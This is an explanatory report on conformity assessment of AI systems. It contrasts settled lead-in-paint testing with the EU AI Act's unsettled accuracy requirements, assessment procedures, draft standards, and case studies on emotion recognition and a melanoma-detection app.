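# Test methods and test quality in the conformity assessment of AI systems

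## What conformity assessment is, and what makes a test good

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets requirements set in advance. It can apply to a toy, a welding process, a laboratory, a person's professional competence or software, and the requirements can come from a law, a technical standard or a contract. Governments use it to keep dangerous goods off the market. Buyers use it to avoid checking every delivery themselves, and exporters depend on it to get authorities abroad to accept tests from a laboratory at home. AI systems became subject to conformity assessment only recently, as laws such as the European Union's AI Act began to set requirements for them and require suppliers to prove that they comply.

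Two international standards organisations, ISO and the electrotechnical body IEC, publish the shared vocabulary of conformity assessment. The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which practitioners cite as ISO/IEC 17000 and which ISO/IEC confirmed in 2025. It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", a definition that also appears in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide for people who design assessment schemes. The demonstration can be negative, so an assessor who proves that a product fails has still carried out a conformity assessment.

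A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation. It can be as exact as a limit in parts per million or as loose as "safe to use". Tests need exact requirements, and much of the difficulty with AI is turning loose requirements into exact ones.

### From selection to surveillance

In November 2001 ISO's committee on conformity assessment adopted what it calls the functional approach, which breaks every assessment into the same series of functions, whatever is being assessed. An importer of painted wooden toys would go through them in this order.

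In selection, the assessor plans which requirements apply, which method to use, and how many toys to take from which shipment. Determination means gathering evidence. For example, a laboratory tests the paint, an inspector examines the toy for small parts, and an auditor visits the factory. In the review, somebody checks whether the selection and determination were suitable and sufficient, and whether the people involved followed the method they had agreed on. The decision is the conclusion on whether the evidence demonstrates that the requirements are fulfilled, and ISO/IEC describes it as the defining activity of conformity assessment. Attestation means issuing a statement of that conclusion, such as a certificate or a mark on the box. Where production continues or the object can change, surveillance follows, in which the assessor repeats some of the activities at intervals so that the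 statement stays valid. A scheme can also give the statement an expiry date, after which the assessment starts again.

The functional approach separates a laboratory's "pass" from an attestation, which everyday speech conflates. A pass covers only the items tested, while an attestation can cover the entire object, which for the importer means every toy in the shipment. Extending the conclusion to untested items requires a separate justification, which a better instrument cannot provide. *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory*, a guide for small businesses from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), describes ten supposedly identical necklaces. Eight had no detectable lead in the clasp, and two had many hundreds of parts per million. The agency also warns importers about "golden samples", good specimens that a distant factory sends for testing before it switches to cheaper materials.

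The rules for all these functions together make up a scheme. A test method is one component of it, and the scheme's author has to decide how tightly to prescribe that method. Loose rules fit many products but let two assessors produce quite different demonstrations under the same name. Tightening the rules makes results consistent but narrows the scope and slows improvement.

### Who examines what

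The table sets out the main activities, with the international standard that governs those who perform each one.

| Activity | What it examines | Who may do it | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | One or more characteristics of an item, by a set procedure | Supplier, customer or independent laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | An item, design or installation, against detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones | Any of the same parties | ISO/IEC 17020 |
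| Validation | A claim about an intended future use: is it plausible? | Any of the same parties | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Verification | A claim about past events or existing results: is it true? | Any of the same parties | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Declaration | The evidence as a whole, ending in a statement of conformity | The supplier | ISO/IEC 17050 |
| Certification | The evidence as a whole, ending in a statement of conformity | An independent third party | ISO/IEC 17065 for products, 17021-1 for management systems, 17024 for persons |
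| Accreditation | The competence, impartiality and consistent operation of a body that tests, inspects or certifies | An authoritative accreditation body; in the EU, the national one | ISO/IEC 17011 |

In conformity assessment, the first party is the supplier, the second is a customer or someone else with a user's interest, and the third is independent of both. Control matters more than employment, so an outside consultant who works under the supplier's direction still counts as first party. An American toy importer must send its product to an independent laboratory and then sign a "Children's Product Certificate". In ISO/IEC terms, the laboratory's work is third-party testing, but the importer's certificate is a declaration, despite its name. The laboratory needs accreditation, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts test by test, so a laboratory that qualifies to test for lead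 in paint may not qualify to test for small parts.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, describes conformity assessment as a hierarchy of levels. One set of standards applies to the product, others apply to the body that assesses it, and ISO/IEC 17011 applies to the accreditation body that checks the assessor.

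Three communities use "validation" differently. Conformity assessors mean checking a claim, as the table describes. Laboratory scientists mean evidence that a test method suits its purpose. Machine-learning engineers mean the trials on held-out data that they use to tune a system during development. *AI Certification*, an analysis by Kuch and Kirmes from the German accreditation body DAkkS, separates a developer's own tests from conformity assessment methods, which have to be standardised, validated and applicable across many suppliers' systems.

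### An ordinary test: lead in toy paint

The test for lead in paint is a good standard of comparison because nearly everything about it is settled. Under the federal regulations (CPSC 2024), paint for consumer use is a banned hazardous product if its lead content, calculated as lead metal, is "in excess of" 0.009 percent of the weight of the dried film, or 90 milligrams per kilogram (90 parts per million, ppm). Until August 2009 the limit was 0.06 percent. Even for this test, the agency's wording is inconsistent, because its web summary, *Lead in Paint*, puts the ban at "0.009% or more", which includes paint exactly at the limit, while the regulation's wording does not.

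The rule fixes the measurand, the exactly defined quantity that a test is meant to measure, as the mass of lead divided by the mass of dried paint. Lead in the wood underneath and the weight of any solvent do not count. The standard method, CPSC's *Standard Operating Procedure for Determining Lead (Pb) in Paint* (2011), follows from that definition. The analyst dries wet paint at 105 °C until its weight is stable across two readings half an hour apart. To test a finished toy, the analyst scrapes off roughly 5 to 100 milligrams of coating, with as little of the underlying material as possible, and treats each colour as a separate part. Acid dissolves the scrapings. A spectrometer heats the diluted solution in a plasma and measures the light that lead atoms emit at a characteristic wavelength. It also measures a second wavelength to check that no other element is interfering.

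For the results to be valid, the analyst must first calibrate the instrument by checking its readings against solutions of known lead content. Each reading must be within 5 percent of the true value. The reading for a control solution from a different supplier must be within 10 percent. Each set of samples includes a blank, which goes through every step without paint, to reveal lead from the glassware or the acid. Each batch also includes a certified reference material, a paint of known lead content, whose result must be within 15 percent of the expected value.

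The percentage of lead in the paint is 0.10 × *c* × *d* / *w*, where *c* is the lead concentration in the solution in micrograms per millilitre, *d* is the volume of the solution in millilitres and *w* is the weight of the paint in milligrams. In the agency's worked example, 10 milligrams of yellow paint in 50 millilitres of solution give a reading of 0.080 micrograms per millilitre, so the paint contains 0.04 percent lead, or 400 ppm, which is more than four times the limit.

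Two problems in the procedure, dilution and averaging, have close parallels in AI testing. Suppose the instrument can detect 0.01 micrograms of lead per millilitre, a figure from another of the agency's examples. If the analyst dissolves 5 milligrams of paint at exactly the legal limit in 50 millilitres, the concentration is 0.009 micrograms per millilitre, and the test detects no lead. Averaging occurs when a laboratory dissolves several colours together to save money. In the agency's example, about 5 milligrams each of red, green and orange paint give an average of 33 ppm, well below the legal limit. But if all the lead came from the red paint, that paint would contain 102 ppm, which is over the limit. Because the law limits the lead in each paint, the laboratory has to test the colours separately.

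The last element is a decision rule, which sets in advance how to treat uncertainty when declaring pass or fail. CPSC gives an example with a different limit, 100 ppm for total lead in a children's product. A laboratory reports 90 ppm, plus or minus 20. The true value could be as high as 110, so the importer may be unable to certify the product without more tests. Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules*, a notice from a network of analytical chemists, names the two usual approaches. Under simple acceptance, a result of 90 passes because it is below 100, and supplier and user share the risk of error. Under a guard band, the laboratory subtracts a margin from the limit. With a margin equal to the uncertainty of 20, only results up to 80 pass, which protects children but means the supplier loses some products that meet the limit.

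### What makes the result trustworthy

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) defines the basic terms. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the true value or, in practice, to an accepted reference value. A lack of trueness is called bias, or systematic error. Precision is how close repeated results are to one another, and analysts usually express it as a standard deviation, a measure of scatter around the average. Accuracy covers both trueness and precision. According to ISO, the term "trueness" was coined because doctors and lawyers, among others, disliked the word "bias". Machine-learning engineers, by contrast, use "accuracy" to mean the share of answers that are correct and "precision" to mean the share of a system's alarms that are justified, which this report calls positive predictive value.

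The invented readings below show why a test needs both properties. Four laboratories each measure the same reference paint five times. The paint's accepted value is 100 ppm and the limit is 90 ppm, so the paint should fail.

| Laboratory (invented) | Readings, ppm | Mean | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true and precise | 99, 101, 100, 102, 98 | 100 | 0 | 1.6 |
| B: precise, not true | 81, 79, 80, 82, 78 | 80 | −20 | 1.6 |
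| C: true, not precise | 78, 121, 93, 112, 96 | 100 | 0 | 16.8 |
| D: neither | 58, 101, 73, 92, 76 | 80 | −20 | 16.8 |

Laboratory B's fault is the dangerous one because its readings agree closely, yet every one of them passes an illegal paint. Only comparison with a known value will expose the fault, however often the test is repeated. Laboratory C looks worse, but its error is easier to reduce because averaging shrinks random error. The mean of 25 such readings would have a standard deviation of about 3.4. Five readings are too few to establish that C has no bias, which is why the definition of trueness refers to a large number of results.

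Precision also depends on what the testers hold constant. Repeatability is the agreement between results from the same tester under the same conditions, where scatter is smallest. Reproducibility is the agreement between results from different testers using different equipment, where scatter is largest. ISO's basic statistical model expresses a single result as *y* = *m* + *B* + *e*, where *m* is the general mean for the item, *B* is an offset specific to the laboratory, and *e* is the random error of that reading. Repeatability reflects only the variance of *e*, while reproducibility also includes the variance of *B*, so a laboratory that only repeats its own tests will tend to overstate the method's precision. ISO limits the scheme to methods that yield one value on a continuous scale, though that value may be calculated from many observations. An error rate over a thousand cases can arguably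 qualify, but a single result of "melanoma" or "not melanoma" cannot.

*Standard Reference Material 2582* (2022), a certificate from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the certified lead content of a powdered paint as 208.8 milligrams per kilogram, plus or minus 4.9. Technicians had ground, sieved and blended the paint, taken from a warehouse ceiling, into one uniform batch. When 36 reference laboratories measured the same material without knowing its lead content, their results averaged 222, with a standard deviation of 30 and a range from 186 to 271. The average is 13 above the certified value. Scatter alone would typically move an average of 36 results by about 5, so the laboratories as a group probably measured somewhat high. They used a variety of techniques, so the spread reflects differences across the field more than the reproducibility of any one method.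 All 36 would still have failed this paint against a limit of 90, but an object closer to the limit would need a better test.

That dependence is why methods need validation, which is evidence that a method is fit for its intended use. For toy paint, the evidence must show that the method dissolves all the lead, detects amounts well under the limit and gives the correct result for materials like those in the toy. The evidence must also cover levels near 90 ppm. ISO notes that a method's accuracy can differ from one level to another, so good performance at 209 ppm does not show that the method is accurate near 90 ppm.

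Measurement uncertainty is the stated spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand, given the result. NIST's plus or minus 4.9 gives that spread at 95 percent confidence. It is a combined standard uncertainty of about 1.9 multiplied by a coverage factor of 2.57. Traceability is the unbroken chain of comparisons, each with its own uncertainty, that connects a result to an agreed reference. A laboratory's reading traces back to its calibration solutions and reference paint, then to NIST's mass spectrometry, and finally to the international system of units. Because of this chain, results in milligrams from laboratories in Shenzhen and Chicago can be compared.

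### Two questions from psychology

So far we have assumed that the measured quantity is the one that matters. Psychologists could never assume this, because they cannot measure intelligence or anxiety directly. They ask about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or property it is meant to measure. An anxiety questionnaire may give highly repeatable scores but mainly measure how willing people are to complain. Psychologists also ask about external validity, the degree to which a test result holds in real use. For example, an applicant who types fast in a quiet examination room may not do so in a busy office.

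The chemist with the paint scrapings seldom has to raise either question. The spectrometer responds to lead, which is what the law limits. When legislators wrote the limit, they answered the construct question of whether total lead in dry paint is a good stand-in for harm to a child, and the laboratory relies on their answer. The lead content is also the same in the nursery as in the laboratory. The chemist still has to ask whether the sampled toys represent the rest, as with the necklaces.

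Physical testing also has borderline cases, in which the test procedure defines the quantity being measured. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the standard dictionary of measurement science, gives Rockwell C hardness as an example of a quantity whose relations to other quantities are purely empirical. A machine presses a diamond cone into steel, and the hardness number is whatever the prescribed procedure yields. Engineers accept this because long experience connects the number to wear and strength. The result of a new test of an AI system's "robustness" or "reasoning" depends on the procedure in the same way, but there is little comparable experience for interpreting it.

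### Where machine learning disturbs the picture

Kuch and Kirmes argue that the general procedures of conformity assessment can handle AI without changes, and that the gaps are in the tests. They say there are no agreed measurands for dataset bias or model robustness, no agreed thresholds, and few reference datasets to serve the same purpose as NIST's paint. Several features of machine learning make these gaps hard to close.

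A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules that engineers write. A training procedure adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system's outputs fit the examples in the data. As a result, nobody can work out from the design how the system will respond to a new input, whereas an engineer can estimate the strength of a steel bar from its grade and diameter.

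AI systems also usually lack a complete specification, because people use machine learning where no one can write down the correct output for every input. The tester therefore has to get reference answers, the answers treated as correct for scoring, from another source.

An AI system's performance depends on its inputs, so an error rate applies only to the kind of cases on which it was measured. A change of clinic or camera can alter the error rate even if the software stays the same. The system can also work badly for one group of patients even when its average performance is good.

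A text-generating model often chooses its words partly at random, so repeated tests can give different results even when the test method is flawless. The tester therefore has to separate variation in the model's outputs from variation caused by the method.

Finally, suppliers update these systems often. A supplier can replace the model without changing the product name, and earlier test results then apply only to a version that customers no longer use.

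## What the rules require, and whether documents can replace tests

Unlike the American rule on lead paint, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, gives laboratories no number to test against. Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose, and the article sets no error rate for any purpose. The article's current wording appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

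Other parts of the Act come closer to describing a test. Article 9 requires the provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market under their own name, to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and include test logs and signed, dated test reports in the technical documentation.

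The Act requires tests, and every assessor will receive documents about them. But the provider picks the metric, the threshold and most of the test cases. The dispute is over whether an assessor can tell from the resulting file that the system works.

### Finding the route

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. A system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of what people use it for.

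The product path has two conditions. The AI must be a product under one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an independent body to assess the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component to a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

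An AI system can be classed as high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists the relevant uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

Article 43 then assigns the conformity assessment procedure. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedures as they stood before the amendment, and the table shows them as amended. Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission can adopt where harmonised standards are missing.

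| Type of system | Procedure | Who assesses | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics (including emotion recognition) | Annex VI or VII, at the provider's choice, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise Annex VII | Provider or notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, the other seven areas | Annex VI, internal control | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
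| AI in products under Annex I, Section A (toys, lifts, medical devices) | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements and parts of Annex VII added | Usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section B (cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery) | The product law's own procedure, once the EU has added matching AI requirements to that law | Depends on the product law | Depends on the product law; 2 August 2028 at the latest for machinery |

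A system that falls under both Section A and Annex III takes the product route.

A hypothetical app that flags possible melanoma in photographs of skin would be high-risk, because software that informs a diagnosis is a medical device in the EU and the law requires a notified body for software with consequences this serious. The app's maker would follow the medical device procedure, and the notified body would examine the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. If the company also sold software that ranks job applicants, that software would fall under the employment entry in Annex III, and nobody outside the company would have to examine it before release.

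Internal control under Annex VI requires the provider to check its quality management system against Article 17, its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and its development process and monitoring plans against that documentation. None of these steps adds a new test, so the evidence on accuracy is whatever the provider's earlier testing produced.

The 2026 amendments also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for some third-party assessments. These assessments cover high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. General-purpose models themselves have separate obligations and a Code of Practice, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

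### When a notified body can test for itself

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the technical documentation and assesses the provider's quality management system, meaning its organised procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI systems. In ISO's functional approach, this is mostly review, since the provider has already gathered the evidence. The body can also take further steps, and the European Commission's official online text, *Annex VII*, sets a different condition for each.

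Data is the easiest thing for the body to get access to. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, but only as far as its tasks require. The provider can grant this access through a remote connection (point 4.3). The body may also demand more evidence or more tests from the provider whenever it needs them for a proper assessment (point 4.4). If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". The word "shall" creates a duty, although "as appropriate" leaves room for judgement.

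Access to the model is harder to get. The body can examine the training and trained models, including their parameters (the values set in training), only when this is necessary to assess conformity. It must first exhaust all other reasonable means, find them insufficient, and give reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply (point 4.5). After certification, the body periodically audits the quality management system and may run additional tests of the certified AI system during these audits (point 5.3).

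Suppose the maker of the melanoma app reports that it catches 94 percent of melanomas (an invented figure), and that all the test photographs came from specialist clinics. The notified body could ask for a second test with photographs taken on ordinary phones. If the maker ran that test badly, the body would have to consider running its own. It would need the app's parameters only for a question it couldn't answer by giving the app inputs and checking the outputs.

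Annex VII does not state whether running a system on new photographs counts as access to the trained model. If it did count, the body could seldom perform its duty under point 4.4 without first meeting the strict conditions of point 4.5. It is more sensible to read those conditions as protecting the model's internals, and to conclude that the provider must let the body run the model. Annex VII also gives no criterion for when a body should be satisfied with the provider's tests. Two competent bodies could read the same report on the melanoma app and disagree about whether they had to test the app themselves.

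### Later dates and unfinished standards

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The requirements were previously due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

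A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An unchanged melanoma app that went on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the private market indefinitely without the test evidence that a competitor launched a month later would need.

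The missing standards have legal consequences. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers, but only once the Official Journal has cited it. In biometrics, a provider can assess its own system only if it has fully applied such standards.

European drafts have the prefix "pr", which the standards bodies drop on approval. Three documents bear directly on testing, and in December 2026 they are at different stages:

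- EN 18286, on quality management, has passed from draft to approved standard. It does not appear to have been cited in the Official Journal yet, and without citation it gives no presumption of conformity. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's account of the draft of October 2025, describes how it turns Article 17 into controls that a company can put in place and an auditor can check.
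- prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, is still a draft, so it has neither approval nor citation. It is the one closest to the question of what a test should measure.
- prEN 18285, on conformity assessment, is also an uncited draft. VDE, a German electrotechnical association, expects it to set out the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence for each requirement, and the roles of provider and assessor.

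A provider can therefore consult an approved text on how to organise its testing, but there is not yet one on how accurate a system must be or how to demonstrate that accuracy. A system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but there is no equivalent rule for accuracy.

In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, made a request about transparency in standard-setting. Transparency is particularly important for AI because legislators wrote "appropriate" and left much of its meaning to standards committees, whereas they chose the lead limit for paint in public.

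### Measure the system or audit the organisation

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) argued that the draft Act demanded a huge volume of documentation but no testable level of quality. Nessler and Hochreiter worked at Austrian research institutions, and Doms at TÜV Austria, which tests and certifies products. They wanted statistical testing to be the mandatory core of every conformity assessment. They also considered human oversight, record-keeping and protection against attacks important, but ranked them below testing.

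Their argument starts from the unpredictability of machine learning. A programmer can sometimes prove that a hand-written function meets its goal, but nobody can prove this for a large trained model, and a small change in the starting values of training can produce a very different model. A model may work on three or four inputs and fail on another that lies between them, so the only way to find out how often it fails is to test it on randomly chosen cases from its intended use.

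A few successful demonstrations prove little, because a system that fails on one case in twenty will still handle ten random cases correctly about 60 percent of the time. Nessler and colleagues also insist that no information about the test cases may reach the training process, not even through what the engineers know. They therefore ask for a precisely defined area of use, minimum performance derived from the risks, and a test on independent random samples.

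Their criticism still partly applies to the final Act. Article 9 requires thresholds, as the draft did, but the provider sets them. The Act asks for "sufficiently representative" test data, a phrase that Nessler and colleagues consider meaningless unless the data are a random sample from a defined population. But they go too far in claiming that a professional system differs from a careless one only in how precisely its use is defined and in statistical testing on that use. A well-tested melanoma app can still harm patients if doctors misunderstand its output or the company ignores complaints.

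Kuch and Kirmes draw a different conclusion from the same unpredictability. They think assessors can examine simple AI systems, such as those with hand-written rules, directly and with some certainty. They think complex systems, such as deep neural networks, need to be assessed indirectly for now, by examining the organisation's management system and the monitoring around the model rather than relying on direct measurement of the model.

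A company with a good management system monitors the conditions in which its model operates, restricts its inputs and checks its outputs, which limits the damage from an unpredictable answer. The international standard for such systems is ISO/IEC 42001. Kuch and Kirmes call certification of these management systems "the only trust anchor available" for complex models. They expect product certification to rely mainly on inspections and audits, with laboratory tests in some cases.

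Nessler and colleagues want a test to show whether one system works in one defined use, so a provider can choose a measure that suits that use. Kuch and Kirmes want test results that authorities in other countries will accept as equivalent to their own, which requires a common method. A trial of the melanoma app on a thousand randomly chosen patients could meet the first aim but not the second, because a competitor might have counted doubtful moles differently.

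"Only trust anchor" is therefore too strong. A single app can be tested validly without a common method, even though two apps cannot be compared fairly. Indirect assessment also depends on measurement more than it seems to. An auditor can confirm that a company reviews its app's error rate every month, but the review protects nobody if the company calculates the rate badly. Statistical testing, in turn, depends on a management system, because a test result covers only one version of the AI system and cases from one period, and someone has to notice when either changes.

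### Procedures borrowed from product law

The EU could have required the Annex VII procedure for all AI inside products. Instead, it used the existing procedures for each product, to spare manufacturers two separate assessments. Jacobs and colleagues examined whether those procedures suit AI. Jacobs, Kuch and Kirmes, three of the paper's four authors, work at the German accreditation body.

Most EU product laws use modules from a common set that legislators adopted in 2008. In Module B, a notified body examines the design or a specimen of the product. The manufacturer can then use Module C to ensure that its production matches the specimen. In Module H, the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system, and the variant H1 adds an examination of the design. Annex VII closely resembles H1.

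Jacobs and colleagues checked which procedures in these laws were available for each category of product. Module H1 was rarely available, with lifts and cableways among the exceptions. Many manufacturers could instead choose modules such as B with C, or G, which involve no compulsory audit of the quality management system and no later surveillance of it.

A single examination of a specimen may be adequate for a steel part, which will behave like the specimen if the factory follows the same process. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single examination is inconclusive for AI, because a system that continues to learn can deteriorate and an opaque one can behave in unforeseen ways. An assessment should therefore cover the organisation behind the system and continue while people use it. Many providers freeze their models before release, so the concern about learning applies to fewer systems than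 the concern about opacity. But even a frozen model can perform worse when its users or their cameras change.

In its original form, Article 43(3) gave notified bodies the power to examine and test AI inside products, but did not add an assessment of the provider's quality management system. The Commission's first proposal for the 2026 amendment would have added this assessment but removed the express provisions on technical examination, so a product under Module H could have passed without anyone assessing the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues criticised the two versions and called for evidence from both quality management assessment and technical examination.

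The final law, adopted by the European Parliament and Council, adds the assessment and surveillance of the quality management system to every product procedure. It keeps the provisions on access to data, further tests and access to models. If a system's training data fail the requirements, the provider must still retrain it before applying for a new assessment. In principle, these provisions answer the main objection to the borrowed procedures, but their use will vary with the product, and no notified body has yet had to apply the full requirements.

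Other objections still apply after the amendment. Most medical devices made for one particular patient need no third-party assessment, even in a high risk class. The AI Act's high-risk classification depends on whether a device needs that assessment, so AI in devices that don't need it is exempt from the Act's high-risk rules, including the duty to test under Article 9. Internal control under Annex VI also involves no outside surveillance after the provider's initial check.

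A third difficulty arises with toys, because EU toy law lets manufacturers that apply harmonised standards assess their own products. Read literally, the AI Act might never treat AI in those toys as high-risk, because toy law does not strictly require an independent assessment. Jacobs and colleagues reject that reading because it would leave the special rule for these manufacturers in Article 43(3) without a purpose. The adopted amendment supports them by confirming that manufacturers can still assess a product containing high-risk AI themselves, provided that they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI. That condition is hard to meet without a usable standard on accuracy.

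### A trial on facial emotion recognition

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reviews the documents of an AI system and then tests a rebuilt version of it. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films a visitor's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot of a film changes accordingly. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition as high-risk and its use in workplaces and educational institutions as banned.

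The researchers had previously assessed the installation's software, EmoPy, with the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue. This is a detailed questionnaire from a German research organisation, and assessors answer it largely from documentation. EmoPy's developers had abandoned it, so the researchers could list its faults but not correct them. For the new study, they rebuilt its neural network from the published descriptions, tested and improved it, and went through the questionnaire again. They covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

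| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Original images in the data | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% (validation data) | 68.19% (test data) |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The documents had described performance mainly through accuracy and tables of which emotions the software confused. An accuracy of 54 percent is poor but well above the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four equally common emotions. When the researchers ran the rebuilt software, they found a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figures: it rated all four emotions as almost equally likely, even when it chose the right one. Its average confidence in its answers was about 27 percent. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads its probability over the possible answers, was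 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four answers.

The researchers matched their copy to the original on accuracy and patterns of confusion, which do not determine confidence, so the original may have behaved differently. The first version was also not trained to produce outputs that can serve as probabilities, and its low confidence may partly be an artefact of converting them. But the test shows that a system with the documented accuracy can have almost uninformative confidence scores, and a reviewer who sees only the accuracy figures cannot rule this out.

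Autischer and colleagues treat the rise in average confidence to 78.7 percent as an improvement in reliability, but part of the rise is overconfidence. A well-calibrated system with an average confidence of 79 percent gives the right answer about 79 percent of the time, and this one was right 68 percent of the time. The first version was far too unsure of its answers, and the improved version is too sure by about ten percentage points. A test that rewards high confidence for its own sake would not detect this, which illustrates why Kuch and Kirmes want agreed measures before assessors rely on tests.

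The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because the two figures come from different sets of images. The researchers added a third collection and halved the number of calm faces. The improved version may well be better, but the 14-point difference reflects changes to both the software and the test.

Reviewing the documents helped with assessing fairness because it revealed that the image collections had no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could compare groups. The researchers used another program to estimate these characteristics and then measured accuracy for each group. The improved software was right for 69.78 percent of female and 66.22 percent of male faces. By race, accuracy ranged from nearly 70 percent for white faces to 62 percent for African-American ones. For people aged 70 and over it was only 45.61 percent.

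The researchers judged the differences by sex and race acceptable without setting a numerical limit. They could not find more images of people over 70 and accepted the result for this group as a known limitation because older people were not the installation's main audience. They passed the system on reliability partly because it exceeded a minimum accuracy of 60 percent. They did not base that minimum on the harm a wrong answer could cause. These choices may matter little for an art installation, but the same people built the system, interpreted the requirements and decided that it had passed.

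This would not count as a conformity assessment under the AI Act, as Autischer and colleagues explain, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and they did not carry out the Act's formal procedure. Emotion recognition is among the biometric systems in Annex III, so a provider that cannot fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications must use a notified body. That body could ask for the confidence scores under point 4.4 of Annex VII, but it would first have to realise that the accuracy figures were not enough.

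The tests would not satisfy Nessler and colleagues either. The researchers who ran them took images from existing research collections and altered them to simulate poor lighting, blur and head coverings. Accuracy fell to 54.89 percent on blurred images, which the researchers considered acceptable because the installation's camera can be controlled. They did not draw a random sample of visitors in front of the film, so the software's error rate in the installation is still unknown.

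## Defining the claim under test

Before testing starts, someone has to turn the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" into a claim that a test could prove wrong. The three things Nessler and colleagues ask for all help with this. The tester needs an application domain, meaning a defined population of situations in which people will use the system, to draw random cases, and a minimum performance to conclude anything from the statistical test.

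A kitchen knife illustrates the problem. "Cutting vegetables" describes its purpose but is too loose to test. A testable question would be how often the knife fails to cut a vegetable when someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The answer would probably be different in a restaurant or in a household in China.

### A population to draw cases from

No formula can give the probability of every photograph a clinic might take. Nessler and colleagues therefore define the application domain as a procedure, described in words, for gathering one random case at a time, so that every kind of case the system will encounter can come up. People who know the field but had no part in the development must all understand the procedure in the same way.

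Suppose the maker of the melanoma app sells it to clinics where family doctors photograph worrying lesions (moles and other unusual patches of skin). Of the lesions they photograph, 2 percent are melanoma. The app gives each lesion a risk score. If the score is above a cut-off, the app flags the lesion and the doctor refers the patient to a dermatologist. To draw a case, the tester picks one lesion, with equal probability, from all those that met the conditions below at the customers' clinics during one year.

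| Condition | Wording in the example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Referral path | A family doctor photographs the lesion because the doctor or the patient suspects skin cancer. No specialist has seen it yet. |
| Camera | One of two named phone models, with a named dermoscope attached (a lighted magnifier that shows structures below the skin's surface) |
| Patients | Adults of all skin types, in the proportions in which they visit the clinics |
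| Exclusions | Lesions that are ulcerated, wider than 2.3 cm, hidden by hair, tattoos or scars, on mucous membranes, genitals, palms or soles, or already biopsied |
| Unusable photographs | They stay in the domain and count as flagged, because the clinic refers the patient |

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months in which a hospital department in England used DERM, an AI system for suspected skin cancer. The AI assessment excluded such lesions, patients under 18 and patients with four or more lesions. Exclusions like these often make a system's task easier, but they also leave some patients without AI assessment.

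DERM could not analyse the original image for 208 of the 1,230 lesions in the study. Excluding such images would mean testing the app on better pictures than the clinics produce. Counting them as flagged would mean that a melanoma in an unreadable image counts as found, although the app recognised nothing. The test results should therefore give the number of such cases separately.

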